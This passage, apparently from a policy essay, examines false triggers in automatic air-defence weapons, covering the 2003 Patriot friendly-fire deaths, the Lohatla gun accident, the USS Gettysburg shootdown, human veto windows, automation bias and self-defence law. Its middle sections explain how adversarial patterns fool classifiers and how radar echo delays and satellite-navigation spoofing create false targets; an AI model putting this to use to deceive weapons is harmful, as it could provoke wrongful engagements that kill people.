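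The battery sent the jet an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely reason is a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could send only the encrypted query because nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler one, which all coalition aircraft also used. A transponder without power might not have answered that either. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace.

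The computer classified the jet automatically, but the crew controlled the launch. They had about a minute to decide and fired, as they had been trained to do. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation called this "perceived self-defense" within the rules of engagement. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

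The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published height and speed procedures, and that the people who wrote them had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. An earlier press report, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had put some of the blame on the pilot, saying that the aircraft had reportedly missed the zone reserved for returning aircraft.

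#### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The two accounts of how it happened differ on whether anyone meant to fire.

According to Hawley, commanders had put the launchers on standby in response to the Tornado accident, so that a battery in automatic mode could not shoot until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18.

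According to Central Command's summary, operators at one battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same error, as did a second battery seconds later. By this account, each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) notes that the summary does not explain how so many operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

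Hawley's version explains it, since the operators would have been looking at a false track rather than the plane. That is a good reason to prefer his version, though he was writing 14 years later and Central Command had the formal investigation. If he is right, the trigger was entirely false, because the software fired at a target that did not exist, on an order that nobody intended as permission to shoot.

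In both accounts, confirmation failed. Suppose each of two radars misreads one harmless track in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same track only once in 100 million tracks. But if the same interference can affect both, they may misread the same track almost as often as either radar misreads one. An operator who sees two matching reports cannot easily tell whether the radars' errors are independent.

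#### The F-16 and the Board's findings

In a third incident, Government Executive reported that a Patriot crew had left its battery in automatic mode and taken cover, and the radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy. The pilot, warned that a radar was targeting the jet, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at the battery, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The battery never fired, so its radar alone provoked the attack.

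The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, a problem many training exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust the software, and this suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. The board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive included a stronger recommendation, that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units".

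The briefing also gives one reason why IFF fails. In earlier tests, so many systems had queried the same aircraft that the transponders became overloaded and stopped responding properly. The equipment is therefore least dependable in crowded airspace, where a wrong shot is most likely. Friendly aircraft are still being shot down. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet its crew had failed to identify. Three American F-15s fell to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026, and the cause was still unknown when New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared.

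After the F/A-18 accident, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another false trigger less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for crews to get permission. The restriction effectively took the batteries out of the war, but it caused no losses because no more Iraqi missiles came.

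### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 an Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at a training centre at Lohatla in South Africa. The first press reports, such as *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described a computerised gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells. The evidence suggests that the accident was not a case of a robot weapon out of control.

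The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun was in manual mode, firing at ground targets. It stood at the right-hand end of a row of eight guns, 20 metres apart. It jammed, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in under a second (this account is from Lekota (2007), *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*).

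A board of inquiry found a break in the mechanical link between the gun's hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Police investigators also cleared the software. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), the defence technology expert Richard Young says he is sure there was negligence. He argues that end-stops, the physical blocks that keep a gun from turning too far, would have prevented the swing, and that the available information suggests they were not in place. The army's full report could settle whether they were, but it was complete and still unreleased when Politicsweb published *Release Lohatlha Report*.

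On this evidence, the accident was not a false trigger, because no software detected a target or chose to fire. It happened when a worn part failed on a gun that people had aimed and were operating by hand. In the gun's electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels inside boundaries that the crew sets beforehand, whereas in manual mode the crew relies on a clamp. Automation might have helped here, though it is uncertain whether the computer limits would have held once the link had broken. Automatic weapons have gearboxes and pins too, so even one with perfect software could kill the people next to it if nothing physical limits where it can point.

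### What changes with trained classifiers

Unlike the written rules in Phalanx and the Patriot of 2003, a trained classifier returns a number that looks like the probability the threshold formula needs, but that number can be badly misleading.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of drones and birds, and it scores a passing object as "drone, 94 per cent". With equal numbers, the score means that the image is about 16 times as likely to come from a drone as from a bird (0.94/0.06). But if only one object in 1,000 near the base is a drone, the probability that this object is a drone is about 16/(16 + 999), or 1.6 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the local mix of drones and birds, but an attack, which they want the classifier to detect, changes that mix.

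A classifier can also give misleading scores to unfamiliar objects. If its only labels are "drone" and "bird", it has to divide 100 per cent between them, even when the object is a kite. The kite may get a high score for one or the other, because the score measures which label fits better, not whether either fits well. Dust, snow or a new camera can have a similar effect on the scores of familiar objects. Designers can add an "unknown" label or a separate test for unusual images, but they have to build those from examples too, which can't cover every case.

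*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, treats brittleness and vulnerability to deception as problems for designers rather than operators, because the conditions for overseeing a weapon are largely fixed once it is in service. The 2003 record only partly supports this. Patriot's over-broad criteria were a design fault that no crew could fix in a minute, and Hawley also used the word "brittle" for engagement rules that did not involve machine learning. But the missing IFF codes and communications equipment were failures in the field that testing the weapon before purchase would not have revealed.

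#### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The change can be very small, because a classifier adds up evidence from many places. A simplified classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight and add the results to get a score, where −4 means a probability of about 2 per cent, zero means 50 per cent and +4 means about 98 per cent. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels. If the average weight is 0.02 in size, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of its range, in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by 40,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 8. That is enough to take the image from about 2 per cent to about 98. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly this way over small changes.

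An enemy who wants to fool a ship's classifier has to paint a pattern on a real object, because he usually cannot edit the images inside the camera. This is much harder than altering a file, since the pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and against a classifier he may never have seen. It becomes easier if he captures a working weapon and can test patterns on it in private.

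A second sensor such as radar also helps, because paint does not change an object's measured speed. A drone that looks like a missile on camera but flies at 50 metres per second should raise doubts, if the designers require the two sensors to agree.

#### Decoys and false signals

A radar measures distance by timing an echo, so a jammer can create a second, false object behind itself by recording the pulse and sending it back slightly late. A delay of 10 microseconds puts the false object 1,500 metres behind the jammer, since the pulse has to travel out and back at the speed of light. If the jammer then shortens the delay by 2 microseconds every second, and shifts the frequency to match, the false object appears to approach at 300 metres per second. That would satisfy a rule based only on course and speed. A camera pointed at the same spot would show empty sky, but on a cloudy night it might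 also fail to show a real object.

Someone can also interfere with the harmless object instead of the weapon. A false satellite-navigation signal can lead an airliner or a fishing boat off course into a sector where a crew has allowed automatic fire. The radar then measures the aircraft's or boat's position correctly, but automatic fire was allowed on the mistaken assumption that nothing harmless would be there.

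Deception causes a false trigger when it makes something harmless look like an attack. This can use up a ship's ammunition or get the ship to shoot at someone else's aircraft. Getting a ship to do this appeals most to a third party that wants two other states to fight, and that party loses little if the trick fails. An attacker mostly wants the opposite, for his missile to look harmless so that the defence misses it. Guarding against one kind of deception can make the other easier. A crew that lowers its threshold for firing because it fears disguised missiles is more likely to fire at something harmless.

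The Missouri's chaff is another example, although nobody meant to deceive the Jarrett. Ships that operate together launch decoys to protect each other, and each ship's automatic weapons have to ignore all those decoys.

### Why there is no accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of hours in which they could have happened. The public has neither figure for automatic weapons. No navy appears to publish how many hours its guns have spent loaded and in automatic mode. Air forces publish better figures for their aircraft. When a member of the British parliament asked in 1988 for the Royal Air Force's rate of major accidents per flying hour, the minister referred him to annual statements (Hansard (1988)).

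The count of accidents is also incomplete. In 1989 the US Navy's list of major accidents covered those that killed someone or did more than $1 million of damage (Los Angeles Times, 1989), so a burst of fire that dented a bulkhead or fell into the sea would probably not be listed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 war, 12 years before the fatal accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Watts and Bode, who compiled public data on 28 air defence systems, warn that many of the systems' technical capabilities are secret and that the rules for how crews use the systems are uncertain.

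Phalanx had three well-known accidents between 1989 and 1996, but its accident rate depends heavily on how many hours the guns spent in automatic mode, and that figure is missing. If they spent a million hours in that mode, the rate was three accidents per million hours. If they spent only 10,000, because crews mostly kept them in standby, the rate was a hundred times higher. The Yugiri accident may not belong in the count if the gun fired on an order.

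Even accurate figures for operating hours could mislead, because a thousand hours in an empty ocean are little evidence of how a system would behave beside an airport. A better measure would be the number of harmless tracks that a system met while it was free to fire, broken down by type and conditions.

Tests can fill part of the gap, but they have to be large. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it misreads fewer than one harmless track in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 harmless tracks without a single error. Patriot's error rate in 2003 was roughly one in a million, and it still killed three people. Showing that a system's rate is below that level would take about three million tracks without an error. Simulations can run that many trials, but only of situations that somebody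 thought to include. The calculation also assumes that later tracks will resemble those in the test, but an enemy trying to deceive the system will deliberately produce tracks that differ.

Manufacturers' safety claims usually leave out how often a weapon could have fired at something harmless. The 2014 claim that Trophy, the tank defence, had defeated dozens of threats in Gaza with no false engagements gives some idea of how many real attacks it faced. To judge the risk of a false trigger, a buyer would also need to know how many birds, bullets and other harmless objects the radar picked up in the same weeks, and how much of that time the launchers were live.

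## What a human supervisor can and cannot stop

Armed forces usually answer worries about false triggers by pointing to the person who watches the system and can stop it. Government policies that require some level of human judgement rest on the same idea. For a supervisor to prevent a false trigger, four things have to be true at once:

1. The supervisor has time to understand a planned engagement and stop it.
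2. The supervisor has information about the target that doesn't come from the machine.
3. The supervisor is willing to overrule the machine.
4. The order to stop reaches the weapon and works.

If any of these fails, the weapon fires at the wrong target even though a person is supervising it. Having a supervisor may still make it easier to assign blame afterwards.

### How long a veto window lasts

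Suppose a ship's software mistakes a friendly jet for a cruise missile and launches an interceptor without human approval. The jet flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 28 km away. The system takes six seconds to launch, and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second. A generous assumption is that a warning appears on the supervisor's screen at once and the supervisor notices it within two seconds. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave volunteers either seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, so this example allows seven. Giving and carrying out an order to destroy the interceptor in flight takes two more seconds.

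The supervisor understands the engagement nine seconds after the warning, when the interceptor has been in the air for three seconds. The jet and the interceptor close at 1,200 metres per second and meet about 28 seconds after the warning. An order to stop is useful only until the 26-second mark, so the supervisor has 17 seconds to veto the engagement.

| Object | Launch | Supervisor understands | Last moment to order a stop | Veto window |
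| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 m/s, first seen at 28 km | 6 s | 9 s | 26 s | 17 s |
| 900 m/s, first seen at 28 km | 6 s | 9 s | 17 s | 8 s |
| 300 m/s, first seen at 10 km | 6 s | 9 s | 11 s | 2 s |

In all of these cases, the interceptor launches before the supervisor understands the situation, so the only way to veto the interception is for the crew to destroy the interceptor in flight. Nobody can recall a bullet, although the Phalanx gun partly compensates by holding fire until its target comes within range.

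The harmless objects a system might fire at are mostly slow, which gives the supervisor more time to intervene, so speed is less of a problem than it looks. Late detection and multiple alarms are more serious. If several warnings appear together and the supervisor checks them one at a time, the third check ends at 23 seconds, with three seconds to spare, and the fourth ends at 30 seconds, after the interceptor has arrived.

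### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The captain decided to shoot, but the information on the crew's screens was badly wrong. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the ship's Aegis system fired by itself.

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships around it, yet its crew had little practice working with them. The cruiser spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

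That evening the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected, so commanders switched more of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the captain, who called his superiors to say he was worried, Air Force Times reports.

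Several failures then made the returning jets hard to recognise. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes most of them. Link 16, the data network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked badly for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment kept failing, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar, and a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre.

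The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. When two F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 pm Greenwich time. The two people in the first jet, which was serving as a tanker, saw a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile leaving the ship. The pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting for one more second. The missile burned out its motor and passed about 30 metres behind the jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

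Nobody on Gettysburg stopped the shooting in time. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed markings for friendly aircraft on what the crew had labelled a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded. The second launch came after the first missile had exploded, leaving a gap of less than two minutes in which a prompt order might have prevented it. It is unclear whether the radio call came within that gap. The worked example's veto window allows two seconds for a stop order, which is reasonable for someone at the right console who has already decided, but the people on Gettysburg who suspected a mistake had to convince somebody else first.

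The investigators held the captain responsible. They called his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that his team had been unable to help him regain his grasp of the situation, and that action at several levels could have prevented the accident. The Navy relieved him of command about a month later. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation as fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

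Accounts differ on how much the equipment contributed to the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which roughly means sailors speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The Navy's response suggests that the equipment mattered a good deal. Since the accident, it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and an officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet.

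The captain had full authority to refuse the shot, but he lacked information from outside the ship's faulty picture. The carrier's crew, a few miles away, knew what the jets were because they were bringing them in to land, but that knowledge did not reach him in time. A second person looking at the same track on another screen would probably have made the same mistake.

A fixed speed rule might have done better. Houthi cruise missiles fly at about 300 metres per second, so a crew could have limited automatic fire to objects faster than 250 metres per second. That would probably have spared a jet slowing to land, though this is a guess because the press accounts do not give the jets' speed.

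### Friendly fire by pilots

People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automatic weapon is involved. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers took to mean missile batteries on the ground. New Lines Magazine reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, and drew a lesson about the dangers of AI.

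Within two days, suspicion had moved to a fighter pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), the Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets.

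The physical evidence is consistent with an attack by a fighter. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six people pointed to a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind, and video appears to show one of the jets with its tail fins missing. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called the single-aircraft account uncorroborated. He also reported that in June three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They too blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, but they had an interest in taking credit and may have been repeating press reports.

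Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026). No final finding appears to have been published. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without naming the shooter.

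If the fighter account is right, the pilot had more ways to check than a ship's crew has with a fast missile. The former pilot said that a pilot would normally send an IFF query, go and look at the aircraft if no friendly reply came, and fire only if it showed hostile intent. Three F-15s flying normally should have passed these checks. But an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and more drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time.

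A similar accident happened on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*), but the full investigation is still open. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the other aircraft was probably also an F-16 and that both were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones.

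Human mistakes have killed far more civilians than any known failure of an automatic mode. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on the role of operators in air defence, examines three cases in which crews shot down airliners, killing 764 people in total: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. Aboard USS Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending while the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded it as climbing.

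A fair test of an automatic defence compares it with tired, frightened people using the same sensors, who also make serious mistakes. Their mistakes don't prove that software would make fewer, because people have controlled far more engagements than software has.

### How readily people overrule a computer

Automation bias is relying on a computer's advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting good advice because it comes from a computer. Horowitz and Kahn ran what is probably the largest experiment on either in a military setting, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

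The participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, then judged ten more in which some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst after each answer, and could then change their answer. In the other condition, they got no advice. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

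The participants who got advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. That figure understates how much they deferred, because random advice on a choice between two options matches a person's first answer half the time, leaving no reason to switch. If people almost never switched when the advice matched their answer, they switched in about 46 per cent of the cases where it didn't.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer on AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested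 made less than two percentage points of difference.

Switching was not always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. A more useful measure is how often a switch corrected a wrong answer rather than replacing a right one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, corrections rose from about 50 per cent of switches to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased. This is decent evidence that education helps people tell good advice from bad.

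The survey is much weaker evidence about a ship's crew, because its participants were ordinary adults with no lives at stake and an adviser that was wrong half the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) deals with part of this problem by comparing the US Military Academy with the general public. It gives reasons to expect more automation bias among officers, including pressure to decide quickly and too little technical training to recognise the risks of AI.

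Supervising a weapon also differs from taking advice on a picture, because the supervisor has to notice one wrong engagement among many correct ones, perhaps hours into a watch. A 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, which Horowitz and Kahn cite, involved a task closer to this. People who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

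### When a veto does more harm than good

Willingness to overrule the machine is not always a virtue. Suppose the imaginary system that catches 99 per cent of attacks and misreads one harmless track in 10,000 has a supervisor who vetoes every engagement that looks wrong. The supervisor's judgement is independent of the software and right 90 per cent of the time.

| Out of 10 million tracks | Peacetime patrol | Heavy attack |
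| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong shots the supervisor prevents | 900 of 1,000 | 810 of 900 |
| Real attacks the supervisor lets through | 10 of 99 | 99,000 of 990,000 |

A supervisor who can veto shots is very valuable in peacetime. In a heavy attack, the same supervisor lets through more than 100 attacks for every wrong shot prevented, so a sensible one would hardly ever use the veto. But crews train for heavy attacks, learn to trust the system, and then spend most of their careers on quiet patrols, where they should be readier to overrule it.

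The Patriot crews of 2003 had much the same problem. Hawley, who led the US Army's internal effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant after that year's friendly-fire deaths, concluded that telling crews to pay closer attention would not be enough (Hawley 2017). The designers had automated what they could and left the crew to watch the result, and people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours in case it makes a rare mistake. The Army had also trained its crews largely through repeated drills, which taught them to carry out a procedure quickly but not to recognise when the software was wrong.

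Hawley argues that automation increases the skill an operator needs, because it takes over the routine work operators used to learn from and leaves them with the cases the software gets wrong. An army that buys an automatic system to use fewer or less experienced people will therefore tend to get poor supervision. His evidence is decades of experience with one weapon, not a controlled experiment, but it agrees with Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who are better at the task defer less to automation.

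### Choosing when and where to switch a system on

A defender of automatic weapons can accept most of this and still argue that people supervise best by deciding beforehand when and where a system may fire by itself, rather than by vetoing individual shots. A captain who considers this in the afternoon has hours instead of seconds, and can use information that radar doesn't provide, such as airline timetables, intelligence reports and the flight plan for that night's strikes. It is also easier to refuse permission when no missile is on its way. A captain who refuses can leave the key out of the firing circuit, which is more dependable than a shouted order.

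This is a strong reply, and it fits both the arithmetic of false alarms and how Aegis captains say they use automatic modes.

But the choice is only as good as the captain's information, which can go out of date within hours. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, the Houthis attacked early, commanders gave the jets new tasks, and the data link failed and came back. If a captain had approved automatic fire that afternoon, expecting the jets to return before any attack, that expectation would have been wrong by nightfall. The crew's ignorance of the IFF fault is even more worrying, because nobody can sensibly decide how much to trust a system without knowing which parts of it are broken.

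Crews could reduce this risk by attaching conditions to the permission. The permission might lapse after four hours unless the captain renewed it, or whenever the IFF equipment failed or friendly aircraft were landing. Software can check such conditions more dependably than a tired watch team, as long as it detects any IFF failure. But the defence may switch itself off just as an attack begins, and an enemy who learned the conditions could time an attack to exploit them.

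The argument that a human already made the decision by switching the gun on is much less convincing at a land border. An operator there usually has minutes to deal with an intruder, so an army that relies only on that earlier decision skips a check it has time to make.

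## When an automatic response counts as lawful self-defence

Shooting down an incoming missile is almost always lawful, whether a person or a computer fires the interceptor. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, and a missile heading for a ship is one of the clearest examples. Automatic return fire is lawful in far fewer cases, because its legality depends on who fired and whether they can fire again. Automatic retaliation is very hard to justify, because its legality depends on the purpose of the response and how much force that purpose requires.

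### Three sets of rules

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A government that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken effective measures.

Unit self-defence is the authority of a ship or other military unit to defend itself without first asking its government. The US standing rules of engagement oblige commanders to use it against a hostile act (an attack under way) or hostile intent (the threat of imminent attack). If a patrol boat fires at a frigate, the frigate's captain may sink the boat, but only the government can decide to bomb the boat's base. Some lawyers treat this authority as a small-scale exercise of the right to self-defence under Article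 51, and others as a separate right. The disagreement matters because a few bullets fired at a ship may not be serious enough to count as an armed attack under Article 51, yet hardly anyone thinks the crew must put up with them.

Once fighting has begun, international humanitarian law also governs each attack. It allows forces to fire at enemy combatants and military equipment that are not threatening anyone, but never to target civilians. In a war, a destroyer may sink an enemy warship that is sailing away, which would probably be illegal in a peacetime crisis. An automatic setting that is lawful during a war may therefore become unlawful when the war ends. When someone crosses a border in peacetime, stricter policing standards usually apply instead of humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles,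 radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that these limits are loosening.

### What counts as an armed attack

The International Court of Justice set out the main test for an armed attack in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had supported rebels in Nicaragua, mined its ports and attacked its oil installations. It said it was defending El Salvador, where rebels were receiving aid from Nicaragua. The Court held that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious enough. Sending armed bands across a border can qualify, but supplying weapons to rebels does not. According to *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026), the United States rejects this threshold and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed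 attack.

*Oil Platforms* (2003) shows how hard the test can be to meet. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and in April 1988 a mine badly damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The Court held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible and had not done so for either attack. It also noted that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 km away, could not have been aimed at that tanker, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. But it left open whether mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

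Radar showing an approaching missile is usually enough to justify interception. A state does not have to wait for the impact, because the attack has already begun. Kleczkowska (2023) calls the legality of such interceptors indisputable in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, which is right if the object really is a missile. A counterattack requires evidence of who launched the missile, and the government may later have to produce that evidence in court.

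An automatic weapon's recordings could help with this. However, some weapons destroy themselves when they attack, like Israel's Harpy drone, which dives into radars. Leys (2020) proposes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that any such weapon should transmit its data before striking. Warships need this rule less because their combat systems keep records on board.

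Leys also suggests that if an autonomous weapon attacks without a direct human command, its victim may have no right of self-defence, because *Nicaragua* distinguished sending fighters from supplying weapons. This argument is weak because the Court was discussing weapons that a state gives to rebels in another country, not weapons it operates itself. Leys expects readers to be sceptical and suggests ways a court could avoid the result.

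### Necessity and the Caroline

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Lawyers still use Webster's phrase for two tests, necessity and imminence. Force is necessary if no reasonable alternative would stop the attack. An attack that has not started is imminent if it is so close that there is no time to try anything else. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but others point out that Article 51 refers only to an attack that "occurs". Force can also come too late to be necessary. In *Nicaragua*, the American measures failed the necessity test partly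 because they began months after El Salvador had beaten back the main rebel offensive.

Webster's last phrase, "no moment for deliberation", applies only when the attack itself leaves no time to deliberate. A government cannot make a slow threat urgent by giving the decision to an automatic gun that never deliberates and fires within five seconds.

Necessity is easy to settle in advance for a missile in flight, because protests, sanctions and negotiations cannot stop it. Once the ship has destroyed the missile, the case for more force is weaker. The launcher may be empty, or the other government may be explaining that one of its officers made a mistake.

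Roscini points out that before using force, a state should normally demand that the attacker stop, unless the demand would be futile. Software that could counterattack would have to make this demand itself or leave a person time to make it. He also argues that a person must be able to interrupt the response if the Security Council steps in. A program could easily detect that the Council had passed a resolution, but the right of self-defence is suspended only if the Council's measures work, and whether they work is a political judgement.

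### Proportionality, and the wrong rule to automate

Suppose a drone damages a frigate, and the force that launched it has 20 more ready at the same site. If proportionality means matching the damage, the frigate's government may damage something of similar value. If it means using no more force than defence requires, the government may destroy the site and all 20 drones. But if the attacker had only one drone and could not attack again, only the first meaning would allow a strike.

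According to Roscini, most scholars prefer to judge proportionality by defensive purpose, and treat the amount of damage as evidence of whether a state went beyond that purpose. The Court has used both purpose and damage as tests. In *Oil Platforms* it found that a United States operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft was a disproportionate response to damage to one American ship, where nobody was killed. However, its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons did not rule out their use when a state's survival is at stake.

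A computer could apply the matching rule fairly easily by estimating the damage and choosing a target of similar value. This would automate reprisals, which the law of self-defence generally forbids. Judging what will stop the next attack is much harder to program.

The Court also assessed the American operation as a whole, not each strike separately. This creates a problem for software that controls only one ship. If ten ships detect the same attack and each sinks one patrol boat in reply, ten boats are sunk even though each ship's software kept to a limit of one. Humanitarian law has a separate proportionality rule, which compares the expected civilian harm from each attack with its military advantage, so a strike can comply with that rule and still be part of an excessive response.

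| Test | Interception | Return fire | Retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed attack | Radar shows the weapon approaching | Also depends on where the shot came from | Depends on who ordered the attack and how serious it was |
| Necessity | Nothing else stops a weapon in flight | Depends on whether the shooter can fire again | Depends on whether more attacks are coming and whether diplomacy could prevent them |
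| Proportionality | Rarely a problem unless people are aboard or underneath | Depends on the weapon used and who is near the shooter | Depends on the purpose and total effect of the response |
| Can people settle it beforehand? | Mostly | In narrow cases | No |

One narrow case for return fire would be when an uncrewed boat is still launching missiles, far out at sea, with nobody nearby. Even then, the programmers would have to be confident that the software had identified the right boat.

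### Machine learning and the decision to use force

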